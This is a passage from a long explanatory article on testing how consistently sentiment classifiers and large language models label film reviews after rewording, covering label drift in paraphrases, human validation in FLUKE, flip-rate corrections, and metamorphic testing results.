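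|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 93% | 90% |
| Different prepositions | 89% | 91% |
| African American English | 83% | 76% |
| Synonyms | 67% | 91% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 43% | 72% |

People had rejected a third of the synonym rewrites that passed the filter. That is worrying for sentiment tests, because one badly chosen synonym can change the verdict. However, people could reject a rewrite for sounding odd or ignoring the instruction, neither of which necessarily changes the opinion. Annotators also agreed much less about synonyms (Cohen's kappa between two annotators was 0.16 to 0.23) than about prepositions (0.76 to 0.92), so the human judgments that the filter had to match were unreliable for synonyms.

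If no rewrite of a text passes, AUGMENT keeps the original. That is sensible in an audit that compares overall accuracy, but a flip-rate test would then compare the review with itself and understate the flip rate. If this happened for 20 percent of the reviews and the classifier flipped on 5 percent of the genuine rewrites, the reported flip rate would be about 4 percent. A researcher should leave such reviews out and report how many there were.

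### FLUKE's two-stage human check

For *FLUKE*, Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the edits and a program to discard those that changed more characters than expected. They then hired annotators through Prolific, a website for paid studies, to check both the edits and the labels, with four people per item.

1. **Validity and fluency.** The annotators saw the original, the edited text and a description of the intended edit. They decided whether the edit was correct and whether the result was fluent and made sense. The majority decided, and a tie went to the annotator who had done better on control questions.
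2. **Blind relabeling.** This is the step described earlier, in which annotators labeled the edited texts without knowing the original labels and the researchers discarded "neutral" ones as ambiguous. The majority label became the new reference label.

The first stage rejects clumsy edits even if the opinion is intact. A fluent edit that reverses the opinion passes the first stage and gets a new label in the second. Annotators who don't know the original label are also less likely to assume that it still applies.

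The table shows how many edits remained after the first stage. The rates combine several classification tasks, so the rates for film reviews alone may differ.

| Kind of edit | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Casual style | 93% |
| Singlish (Singaporean English) | 86% |
| Added word or phrase of judgment | 86% |
| Added word joined by "and" or "or" | 84% |
| Names and objects from other regions | 82% |
| Old-fashioned words | 80% |
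| Active to passive | 76% |
| Synonyms, idioms and other replaced words | 75% |
| Negation | 73% |
| Shorter or longer text | 72% |
| Changed linking words, such as "because" | 63% |
| Compound words | 61% |
| Swapped roles, as in "Bob sued Bill" | 59% |
| Words with a prefix or suffix added or removed | 50% |

GPT-4o was best at changing the style of a text and worst at edits that needed a particular kind of word. Even for synonyms and similar replacements, a quarter of the edits failed. A researcher who skips this stage would include those failed edits in the test.

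The annotators often disagreed in the first stage, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.14 for prefixes and suffixes to 0.53 for casual style. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that alpha is unsuitable here because it assumes a fixed set of observers, and they cite majority agreement of 78 to 91 percent instead. Their objection seems mistaken, since alpha compares the labels within each item no matter who gave them. If their percentages are the average share of annotators who chose the majority answer, they are also less impressive than they look, because four people choosing at random between two answers would average 69 percent.

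For sentiment, the appendix gives a label-change rate only for negation, and not for changes of style or vocabulary, which are closer to ordinary paraphrase. Negation is supposed to change the meaning, so this rate does not measure accidental drift. After negation, 53 percent of the sentences got a new label, and a surprising 47 percent kept the old one. The edits included partial negations such as "seldom" and double negations such as "not unafraid", which may not change the verdict. A "not" can also apply to a detail, as in the invented sentence "The hero does not smile once, and I loved him for it." A researcher who either reversed every label or reused the original ones would therefore mislabel about half of these sentences.

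The "neutral" option doesn't remove every ambiguous item. Annotators had to decide which way a mixed sentence leans, and their instructions included "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as an example of a negative one. A reader could take that sentence as part of a recommendation. Instructions like these keep more items in the test, including some that readers would disagree about.

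Checking by hand is affordable for a test of this size. The two stages together cost 7,233 euros for four tasks with about 1,700 finished items each, or a little over one euro per item.

### How often the label survives

The largest human check of whether edits preserve a text's label concerns adversarial edits. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) ran twelve automatic attacks against three classifiers from before the era of large language models and collected 1.5 million edits that changed the label a classifier assigned. One original review included the words "the acting is amateurish". Two attacks misspelled "amateurish", and a third replaced it with "enthusiastic". All three edits changed the classifier's label from negative to positive, but the new label was correct for the third because that edit had made the sentiment positive.

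Five paid workers rated each of 5,581 edited texts from 1 to 5. A positive label counted as preserved if the median rating was above 3, and a negative label if it was below 3. By this rule, 52.4 percent of the labels were preserved for IMDB, 50.7 percent for SST-2 and 48.3 percent for tweets about climate change. About 81 percent were preserved for three collections of abusive comments, where the workers rated toxicity.

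The gap is probably because an insulting comment usually remains insulting after a word or two changes, while a single adjective can decide whether a short review is positive or negative. But that doesn't explain the result for IMDB, whose reviews are long and tend to repeat their verdicts. Part of the loss there may come from the scoring rule, which counted a median of exactly 3 as a failure for any positive or negative text, so a mixed review could fail without any edit. The 51 percent average for sentiment therefore doesn't mean that the other 49 percent of the texts expressed the opposite opinion.

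Roth and colleagues compared adversarial rewrites with ordinary paraphrases, using sentences from Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news labeled positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. All the rewrites had changed the classifier's label and passed the automatic filters for similarity, contradiction and fluency. Three of the researchers judged whether each rewrite kept the original sentiment, without knowing which method had produced it. They judged the sentiment unchanged in 59 percent of the rewrites from the team's own adversarial paraphraser, 50 percent of those from an attack that replaced, added and deleted single words, and all of those from the ordinary paraphraser, which was the same model before its adversarial training.

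So the filters let through a large share of changed opinions when the rewriter had been trained to look for them. The perfect score for ordinary paraphrase is encouraging, but it comes from only 18 of the 41 originals, those with ordinary paraphrases that changed the classifier's label. By the rule of thumb for zero events, the true share with label drift could still be as high as about 17 percent. The judges also saw the original next to each rewrite, which may have made them more likely to see the same sentiment than blind annotators like those in *FLUKE* would have been.

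Despite the 100 percent result, ordinary paraphrase may sometimes alter an opinion. The program that Mammar Kouadri and colleagues used got about a fifth of its rewrites wrong before filtering. The error rate depends on the rewriter, the labels and the length of the texts, so a researcher has to measure it for each test.

### Correcting the flip rate for label drift

If people have relabeled a sample of the rewrites, the result can be used to correct the flip rate. Suppose there are two labels, and let $d$ be the share of rewrites whose correct label differs from the original's. Let $e$ be the share of pairs on which the classifier errs, either by giving different labels to the same sentiment or by giving the same label to opposite sentiments. The flip rate $f$ then has two parts:

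$$f=(1-d)\,e+d\,(1-e)$$

The first part is the faithful rewrites on which the classifier wrongly changes its label. The second is the rewrites that reversed the opinion, on which it rightly does so. Multiplying out gives $f=d+e(1-2d)$, and therefore

$$e=\frac{f-d}{1-2d}$$

With a flip rate of 8 percent and label drift of 5 percent, $e$ is 0.03 / 0.90, or about 3.3 percent. In a test with 1,000 pairs, 50 rewrites would have a new correct label, and the classifier would change its answer on about 48 of them. It would also change its answer on about 32 of the 950 faithful rewrites. Most of the 80 observed flips would therefore be correct responses to a changed review.

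With two labels, $e$ is the unrobustness score in *FLUKE* divided by 100. Otmakhova and colleagues compute the score from a new label for every edited text, while the formula estimates $e$ from the overall rate of drift.

These numbers also show why adversarial studies can't supply the value of $d$ for an ordinary test. Asthana and colleagues kept only successful attacks, which is like looking only at the 80 flips here. The sentiment is unchanged in 32 of those flips, or 40 percent, compared with 95 percent of all the rewrites. An attack also tries many edits on each text, which makes the selection even stronger.

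The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the accuracy of the estimate of $d$. If annotators relabel 200 rewrites and find ten with a new sentiment, the estimate is 5 percent, but the Wilson interval is about 2.7 to 9 percent. With $f$ at 8 percent, $e$ could then range from below zero to 5.6 percent, even before counting the uncertainty in $f$. If annotators instead relabel 1,000 rewrites and find 50 changes, the range for $e$ narrows to about 1.7 to 4.5 percent.

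Annotators' mistakes also count as drift. Suppose their labels differ from the reference labels for 2 percent of unedited texts, which is realistic given that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed doubtful labels for 2.9 percent of the IMDB test reviews. If such mistakes are equally common among rewrites that changed the sentiment and rewrites that kept it, the same formula applies to the annotators. A measured drift of 5 percent then corresponds to a true drift of (0.05 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.04), or about 3.1 percent, and $e$ rises from 3.3 to 5.2 percent. Researchers can estimate the annotators' error rate by mixing unedited originals into the set that the annotators label.

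The formula also assumes that the classifier errs equally often on rewrites that reversed the opinion and on rewrites that preserved it. Ambiguous rewrites break this assumption. An accidental change of opinion usually ends up close to the border between positive and negative, as when "I would watch it again" becomes "I could sit through it again". The annotators may narrowly prefer "negative" for such a text while the classifier still answers "positive". If $e_0$ is the error rate on faithful rewrites and $e_1$ the error rate on the changed ones, the flip rate is

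$$f=(1-d)\,e_0+d\,(1-e_1)$$

Suppose the classifier misses 40 percent of the changes because they are so slight. With $f$ at 8 percent and $d$ at 5 percent, only 3 percentage points of the flips are correct responses to changed reviews. The error rate on faithful rewrites is then 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 percent instead of 3.3 percent. A researcher can avoid assuming a miss rate by checking the rewrites behind all the flips and a random sample of the rest. A truly divided text, however, has no correct label, and it is unclear whether to count it in $d$.

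Neither version removes disagreement between repeated calls on the same input, so the researcher still needs to call the model more than once per input. The simple formula also doesn't work with three or more labels, because a classifier can change its label when the sentiment changes and still choose the wrong one.

### Does strict filtering leave only easy reviews?

A researcher can discard every rewrite that anyone suspects of changing the sentiment, instead of correcting for drift. One objection is that these doubtful rewrites tend to come from mixed reviews, where classifiers are also most likely to change their answer. Removing them would make a model look more consistent than it will be on ordinary customer reviews.

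The effect can be large. Suppose a test has 900 clear reviews with a flip rate of 1 percent and 100 mixed reviews with a flip rate of 20 percent. The overall rate is 2.9 percent. If the filter removes 5 percent of the clear reviews and 80 percent of the mixed ones, the rate falls to 1.4 percent, although the classifier is the same.

Many of the label flips that filtering removes are not good evidence of inconsistency. If readers can't agree whether a rewrite is positive, the model may be reasonable to change its label after a small change in the text. Keeping these rewrites can overstate inconsistency, though removing them can also understate it.

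Having people label both the originals and the rewrites removes much of the difficulty. A filter that uses only the rewrite can't distinguish a review that was always mixed from one that the rewriter made vague.

| Readers of the original | Readers of the rewrite | What the rewriter did | What to do with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree on the same label | Preserved the sentiment | Count a flip as inconsistency |
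| Agree | Agree on the opposite label | Reversed the sentiment | Use the new label or leave it out |
| Agree | Disagree | Made the opinion less clear | Write another rewrite |
| Disagree | Agree | Made the opinion clearer | Write another rewrite |
| Disagree | Disagree | May have preserved a mixed opinion | Keep it and report it separately |

The test should include the pairs in the last row because companies will send such reviews to their classifiers. The flip rate for these pairs measures how much the output depends on wording when the opinion is mixed, but not how often the classifier is wrong. Readers may be divided on both versions even if the rewrite isn't faithful, so someone should also compare the texts side by side.

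Replacing a failed rewrite is better than dropping the review because it keeps the mix of easy and hard reviews the same. Some reviews, especially short ones that depend on a joke or a single word, may still have no acceptable rewrite after several attempts. The researcher should report the number of these reviews, how often readers disagreed about the originals, and the flip rate before and after filtering.

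## What else changes when a language model rewrites a review?

A rewrite can keep the reviewer's verdict and still be easier or harder to classify than the original. Suppose a model labels a hesitant review positive with probability 0.6, and a rewriter produces four bolder versions that the model labels positive with probability 0.9. Two runs on the original agree 52 percent of the time, the original and a rewrite 58 percent, and two rewrites 82 percent. Average agreement across all pairs of the five versions is about 72 percent. It would have been 52 percent if the rewrites had been as hesitant as the original, so the model looks more consistent only because the rewrites are easier. If the probabilities are reversed, with a clear original and four hesitant rewrites, agreement falls from 82 to 54 percent.

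Clearer rewrites can also raise the flip rate. If a model at temperature zero wrongly labels the hesitant original negative but labels the four clear rewrites positive, all four count as flips.

There is a little evidence that paraphrasing makes reviews clearer. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 paraphrase 2,000 Amazon reviews. A simple sentiment classifier was right 88.5 percent of the time when trained and tested on the originals, and 89.9 percent when trained and tested on the paraphrases. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

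### Tone

Two experiments on essays found different changes of tone. In one, *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked language models to improve argumentative texts and scored the sentiment of the English ones from −1 to +1. With a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the average score fell from 0.13 to 0.11. About 46 percent of the texts became more negative and 27 percent more positive. A text counted as changed if its score moved by more than 20 percent, so a text at 0.10 needed a change of just over 0.02. Because the original texts were mildly positive, Huber and Niklaus describe the overall effect as a move toward neutral.

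Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. They counted emotional words with a standard word list. Positive words became 37 to 54 percent more common and negative words 24 to 38 percent more common, while the students' own revisions typically changed either kind by less than 5 percent. (The paper's introduction says that both roughly doubled, which is more than these figures show.)

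Part of the difference may come from the measures. If a rewriter adds equal amounts of praise and criticism, a net score can stay the same while separate counts of positive and negative words both rise. A word list also ignores context, so it would probably count "crashes" as negative even in "fewer crashes". But the measures can't explain all of it, because positive words increased more than negative ones, which should have made the net tone slightly more positive. The models and instructions also differed. Huber and Niklaus showed their models examples of improved arguments, while Abdulhai and colleagues gave theirs an expert's comments on each essay in some runs but not others. The topic is a weaker explanation, since Huber and Niklaus included drafts from the same essay collection.

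Neither experiment used reviews, and both used instructions to improve the text rather than paraphrase it. If a rewriter moves reviews toward neutral, agreement will usually fall, especially when "neutral" is one of the labels. Stronger praise in a favorable review would raise agreement. Adding both praise and criticism could lower agreement by making a one-sided review look mixed.

Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. Reviewers often give their verdict in an adjective or in the first person, as in "I would watch it again", so such edits are likely to change the sentences that give the verdict.

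### Certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how often models make a statement sound more or less certain when they rewrite it. Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings, and GPT-5.4 mini judged which version expressed more certainty. Depending on the model, between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the original. Across these paraphrases and news-style rewrites combined, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

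These rates are approximate because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Krippendorff's alpha among the human judges was only about 0.25, although GPT-5.4 mini matched their average view better than a typical single judge did.

When a rewrite removes a hedge, the effect on agreement depends on what the reviewer hedged. Changing "I think it's probably worth seeing" to "It's worth seeing" makes a positive review easier to classify and raises agreement. Changing "The plot may be a little thin, but I enjoyed it" to "The plot is thin, but I enjoyed it" strengthens the complaint, which could lower agreement.

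Better instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the average share of changed paraphrases fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent. With these instructions, increases and decreases were about equally common. Setting the temperature to zero made the problem worse.

Rewriting a review repeatedly can also change it further. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences five times, each time from the previous version, it raised the certainty of 20 percent of them after the first paraphrase and 40 percent after the fifth. Every rewrite in a rewording test should therefore start from the original review.

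### Rewrites that resemble one another

Language models also make different people's writing more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish Reddit stories and computer science abstracts written before ChatGPT. The variance of a writing complexity score fell in most cases, and the statistically significant drops ranged from 21 to 50 percent. Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that hotel reviews paraphrased by AI resembled each other more than they resembled the human originals, as cited in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026).

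Sourati and colleagues compared texts by different authors, so they didn't measure how similar several rewrites of one review are. But a model that gives different people's texts the same style will plausibly also use much the same wording each time it rewrites one review.

Rewrites that are similar to each other can inflate agreement between their labels. Suppose a classifier would label 80 percent of the natural wordings of a review positive and 20 percent negative. The table compares four rewrites chosen independently from those wordings with four near-copies that always share a label.

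| | Independent rewrites | Near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the original and a rewrite agree | 68% | 68% |
| Chance that two rewrites agree | 68% | 100% |
| Expected observed agreement, all five versions | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Chance that all five labels match | 33% | 68% |

The expected flip rate is 32 percent in both cases because it depends only on how each rewrite compares with the original. When the rewrites are near-copies of each other, though, the four comparisons provide about as much information as one. Resampling whole reviews gives the flip rate a suitably wide margin of error, but it doesn't lower the inflated agreement or show how the classifier would label wordings that the rewriter never produces.

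Adding a second rewriter may not solve the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues compared embeddings of the essays before and after revision and found that all three models had moved them in much the same direction. The students' own revisions moved the embeddings less, and in many directions.

### Length and order

Language models often change the length of a text when they rewrite it, even if they weren't asked to. The models that Huber and Niklaus tested shortened essays by about 5 to 37 percent on average but lengthened very short arguments by about 40 percent. They also merged sentences and used longer words. If the same happens with reviews, models will tend to shorten IMDB reviews and lengthen SST sentences.

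Shortening a review raises agreement if the rewriter cuts plot summary and keeps the verdict, but lowers it if the rewriter cuts some of the passages that repeat the verdict in a long review. Lengthening a short review can raise agreement by adding a second sign of the same opinion, though the reviewer never wrote it.

A rewriter can also move the verdict to a different part of the review. In *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias*, Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) had one model pick the most important phrase in each of 1,000 IMDB reviews and a second model rewrite each review twice, once with that phrase at the start and once with it at the end. Language models tend to neglect the middle of a long text, so the verdict's position could affect the label. Labels should agree less across rewrites if some open with the verdict and others put it in the middle, and more if the rewriter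 always opens with it.

The rewrites changed more than the position of the key phrase. One original is a 107-word horror film review with the key phrase "poor acting". The version that opens with this phrase has 95 words, and the version that ends with it has 78. One actor's "above-average job" became "excelled" in the first rewrite and "a decent job" in the second. The average BERTScore was still about 0.90 for both sets of rewrites. Both sets had higher perplexity than the originals, so their wording was less predictable.

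Yusupov and colleagues measured how similar the models' internal representations of the words became, but did not collect sentiment labels. They warn that their results may partly reflect the rewriting rather than the position. A researcher could test position alone by moving whole sentences, without changing any words, in reviews that still make sense afterward.

### One model as rewriter and classifier

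A model may seem more consistent than it is when it labels reviews that it rewrote itself. It might classify its own wording more confidently than wording written by people. It might also misread a review in the same way when rewriting it and when labeling it. For example, a model that misses the sarcasm in "Great, another two-hour car chase" might rewrite it as "It has another great two-hour car chase." It would then probably label both texts positive, and the test would count an agreement even though the original was negative.

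GPT-4o both made the edits for *FLUKE* and was tested on them, so Otmakhova and colleagues looked into this concern. For each kind of edit, they compared the share that human annotators accepted with GPT-4o's robustness to that edit, and found no clear relation. Singlish rewrites often changed whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, even though it made them well, and it was more robust to added prefixes and suffixes, which it made badly. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that a model's own edits can be used to test it.

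Their comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o were five points more robust to all its own edits than to another rewriter's, the correlation between skill and robustness would stay the same. With only about 15 kinds of edit, a correlation also has to be around 0.5 to be statistically significant. The annotators had already removed the edits that GPT-4o got wrong, so the comparison is weak evidence about a test without such checks.

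A better check is to have two models each rewrite the same reviews and label both sets of rewrites. Here are some invented flip rates:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites by model A | 3% | 6% |
| Rewrites by model B | 5% | 5% |

Each model changes its label less often on its own rewrites than on the other model's. If the only difference were that model A made gentler edits, both models would change their labels less often on A's rewrites. The pattern suggests that at least one model's own wording is easier for it to classify, and adding a third model could help show which one.

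### An example from claim verification

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (October 2026) has a useful design, although it tests scientific claims rather than reviews. Eleven open models, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, decided whether a table or figure supported each claim. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the claims for five everyday purposes: correcting grammar, improving fluency, matching a conference's style, impressing reviewers and sounding more cautious. The researchers wrote five prompts for each purpose and assigned one at random to each claim, so that no result depended on a single prompt. They also tested inserting a single decorative word, such as "notably", or a cautious one, such as "roughly".

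Every model judged every version ten times at a temperature of 1.0. The label was the majority answer, and the probability was the share of "support" answers. The table shows the flip rates, averaged over the 11 models and over supported and refuted claims.

| Change to the claim | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| One decorative word | 7.2% |
| One cautious word | 7.6% |
| Grammar | 8.0% |
| Fluency | 8.7% |
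| Conference style | 9.5% |
| Impressing reviewers | 10.9% |
| More cautious tone | 11.1% |

A single added word caused almost as many flips as a grammar rewrite. Much of the flip rate is therefore probably due to chance, but the researchers didn't run the original claims a second time, so we can't tell how much. The differences between purposes are more informative, because chance should affect all of them about equally.

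More cautious wording also shifted the models toward accepting claims, whether or not the claims were true, which the flip rates don't show. Each claim appeared once with evidence that supported it and once with altered evidence that refuted it. The probability of "support" rose by an average of about 0.04 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same because most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so such small shifts rarely crossed 0.5. The paper suggests that the effect on labels could be considerably larger for subjective cases, which would include mixed reviews.

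Some of the cautious rewrites changed the meaning, for example by putting "roughly" before an exact number. The researchers rechecked one model without the rewrites that had a hedge just before a number or comparison, and the shifts were nearly as large. When they repeated part of the experiment with a second rewriter, cautious wording had a similar effect, but trying to impress reviewers had a weaker one, which almost vanished for refuted claims.

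### A design for reviews

A similar test for reviews could use 500 originals, half positive and half negative. Two people would each paraphrase every review, and two models from different companies, neither of them the classifier, would each rewrite it twice. Each review would then have seven versions, including the original, and classifying every version twice would take 7,000 calls.

The researcher can then report agreement separately for each kind of pair:

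| Pair | What can cause disagreement |
|---|---|
| The same text twice | Chance |
| The original and a human paraphrase | Chance, wording and the person's habits |
| Paraphrases by two people | Chance, wording and differences between the two people |
| The original and a model's rewrite | Chance, wording and the model's habits of tone, certainty, length and order |
| Two rewrites by the same model | Chance and the variety of wording within one style |
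| Rewrites by two different models | Chance, wording and differences between the models' styles |

Suppose the classifier's agreement is 0.98 between two rewrites by the same model but 0.94 between paraphrases by two people. The 0.94 better predicts how the classifier will treat customers who express the same opinion in their own words, and a single average over all the pairs would hide the difference. If agreement were 0.98 between the model's rewrites but only 0.94 between the rewrites and the original, that would suggest the model had shifted all its rewrites in the same direction.

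The researcher should give all the rewriters the same neutral instruction, in several wordings, to keep the tone, the certainty and roughly the length of the original. The researcher could replace any rewrite that is more than 10 percent longer or shorter than its original, but a rewriter may pad a short text with opinions to meet a strict limit. The researcher could instead allow any length and then compare only pairs of similar length. Belem and colleagues used this method to study changes in certainty and found that length did not fully explain them.

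Human and model paraphrases should also match in how much they reword the text. The students in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues changed their vocabulary much less than the models did. If human paraphrases produce fewer flips, the reason may just be that people replaced fewer words.

Human paraphrases are useful only if people really wrote them. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays from 2021 because those predate ChatGPT, but anyone who pays for new paraphrases today has to make sure the writers don't use a language model.

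Language models may also have written some of the original reviews. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) report in *DSIPA* that rewriting a text in a neutral tone changes its pattern of sentiment less if a language model wrote the original. A rewording test on such reviews may therefore find less disagreement than one on reviews that people wrote. Recent reviews are less likely to be in a model's training data but more likely to be partly AI-written, so it would help to include some from before late 2022 and report their results separately.

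## How often do models change their label when a review is reworded?

Few researchers have given reworded reviews to large language models and counted the changed labels. The most careful test, *FLUKE*, included five large language models and used sentences from film reviews. On the edits closest to ordinary paraphrase, four of the models switched between a right and a wrong label on about 3 percent of the sentences, and the fifth did so on about 8 percent. Other studies report much higher rates, but they used older classifiers, chose rewrites likely to fool the model, counted other failures along with changed labels, or tested a different task.

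### Film-review sentences in *FLUKE*

Otmakhova and colleagues tested eight models on SST-2. They trained three small, older models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) on the task, and only prompted three general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1). The other two, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, are reasoning models.

The table gives each model's unrobustness score as a percentage. For edits that keep the correct label, this score equals the flip rate. Most rows use about 100 pairs, but the row for swapped roles uses only 66.

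| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 23 | 21 | 25 | 17 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Added word or phrase of judgment | 19 | 16 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| Active to passive | 9 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Singlish | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Names and objects from other regions | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
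| Swapped roles | 5 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Casual style | 9 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Changed linking words | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Synonyms, idioms and other replaced words | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Prefixes and suffixes | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Compound words | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Old-fashioned words | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
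| Shorter or longer text | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Capital letters | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Added word joined by "and" or "or" | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Spelling mistakes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Punctuation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average of all edits** | 6.5 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| **Average of five paraphrase-like edits** | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

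The 95 percent confidence intervals are wide because there are so few pairs per edit. The interval is 0.2 to 5.4 for a score of 1, 2.2 to 11.2 for a score of 5, and 5.5 to 17.4 for a score of 10. On passive sentences, the intervals for GPT-4o (4) and Claude 3.5 (10) overlap. The paper gives an interval of 0 to 0 for a score of 0, which can't be right, since Wilson's method gives 0 to 3.7.

The averages over all edits are more precise than the paper's intervals suggest. The paper gives GPT-4o's average of 4.2 an interval of 2.0 to 9.5, calculated by averaging the endpoints of 17 separate intervals. The average covers about 1,640 pairs, so its margin of error is closer to one percentage point if the pairs are independent. Claude 3.5's higher average is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could explain most of the differences among the other four language models.

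The last row averages the results for the edits most like ordinary paraphrase: passive voice, casual style, replaced words, old-fashioned words and changed length. Each model has 500 pairs of original and edited reviews for these edits. The three small models labeled one version correctly and the other incorrectly in 89 of 1,500 pairs, or 5.9 percent. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 together did so in 28 of 1,000, or 2.8 percent.

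GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also changed their labels in 28 of 1,000 cases. On these five edits, the reasoning models have an advantage only if Claude 3.5 is counted among the general models, although Otmakhova and colleagues write that reasoning seems to improve robustness on this task. The general models ran at temperature 0 and the reasoning models at temperature 1, so chance may explain more of the reasoning models' changes.

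Claude 3.5 changed its labels after many kinds of edit. The label changed for 7 percent of the sentences when only capital letters changed, and for 12 percent when a linking word changed. Replies that broke the required format or unstable answers to identical text could produce this pattern, but trouble with one kind of wording would not. Repeated calls with the same text would have helped to distinguish the two possible causes.

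The researchers also tried telling GPT-5 which kind of edit each text had undergone, but its average score for sentiment got slightly worse, rising by 0.2 points.

### Added opinions and negation

Two edits that are not paraphrases stand out for every model. One adds a word or phrase that expresses an opinion, as when "She turns her down" becomes "She coldly turns her down." The five language models scored between 10 and 16 on this edit. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that an extra opinion word easily misleads a model when the sentence already expresses an opinion. The same problem can affect ordinary rewording tests, because language models tend to add adjectives when they rewrite a text, as Abdulhai and colleagues found with essays.

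The scores for negation are even higher, but they aren't flip rates, because human annotators gave 53 percent of the negated sentences a new label. Under the earlier formula for label drift, the flip rate would barely distinguish a model that made no mistakes on these pairs (53 percent) from one that erred on 17 percent of them (52 percent).

A model that labeled every original review correctly but ignored every negation would have an unrobustness score of about 53. The five language models scored 16 to 18, so they handled most negations correctly but went wrong on about one pair in six.

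### Metamorphic tests

In metamorphic testing, the tester states how the outputs for an original and an altered input should be related, then checks whether they are. CheckList's invariance test is one example. Another test checks that a review gets a more positive score after someone adds praise.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest such study of language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of those relations. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral, using 1,000 texts from each of four datasets, including SST-2.

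On sentiment, 25 percent of the tests broke the expected relation, which looks far worse than the results in *FLUKE*. But the tests include scrambled letters and typing mistakes, and some of the edits are supposed to change the answer, so the figure isn't a flip rate for paraphrases. In other tests, the researchers replaced full stops with exclamation marks or put nouns and adjectives in capitals and expected a stronger sentiment, so a model that reasonably kept the same score failed.

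Many of the failures were false alarms. Cho and colleagues inspected 967 failures from all four tasks and judged 62 percent of them to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed the meaning too much or too little. Hermes 2, one of the models under test, produced the more complex edits.

One of the 36 relations serves as a control by giving a model the same text twice, so the answers should match. The answers differed in 10 percent of these tests, compared with 17 percent when Hermes 2 had paraphrased the text. Both figures average over sentiment, question answering, inference between sentences and relations between named things, in somewhat different proportions, so the seven-point difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of paraphrase. Still, the comparison suggests that a large part of the disagreement would have appeared without any rewording.

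Cho and colleagues also reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times. Only 28 percent failed in all ten runs, and about 39 percent failed in five or fewer. They conclude that unstable output is not a major concern, since most failures occurred in a majority of runs. That may be good enough for software testers who want to find faults, but the instability is a serious problem for estimating how often wording changes a label, because a single comparison counts an occasional failure the same as one that occurs every time.

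A smaller test of a model trained for the task gave much better results. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, altered about 200 short reviews and gave them to DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT already trained on SST-2. The label stayed the same for 100 percent of the reviews after synonym replacement, 98.5 percent after typing mistakes and 96.5 percent after changes in word order. In the word-order test, the label changed for only about seven of the 200 reviews, a sample small enough that the true rate could be from 1.7 to 7 percent.

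The perfect score for synonyms may be weak evidence that the model labels reworded reviews consistently, because Karanam and Bhargav used a fixed list of replacements, and a review containing none of the listed words would stay the same. The model's confidence changed by only 0.0011 on average, as one would expect if many reviews were unchanged.

DistilBERT changed its label for only 28.5 percent of the reviews when they were negated. Karanam and Bhargav count the rest as failures because they assume that negation always reverses the sentiment. The annotators in *FLUKE* found that negation reversed it only about half the time. The two studies used different negations, so the true failure rate is unknown, but it is probably well below 71.5 percent.

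### Rewrites chosen to fool the classifier

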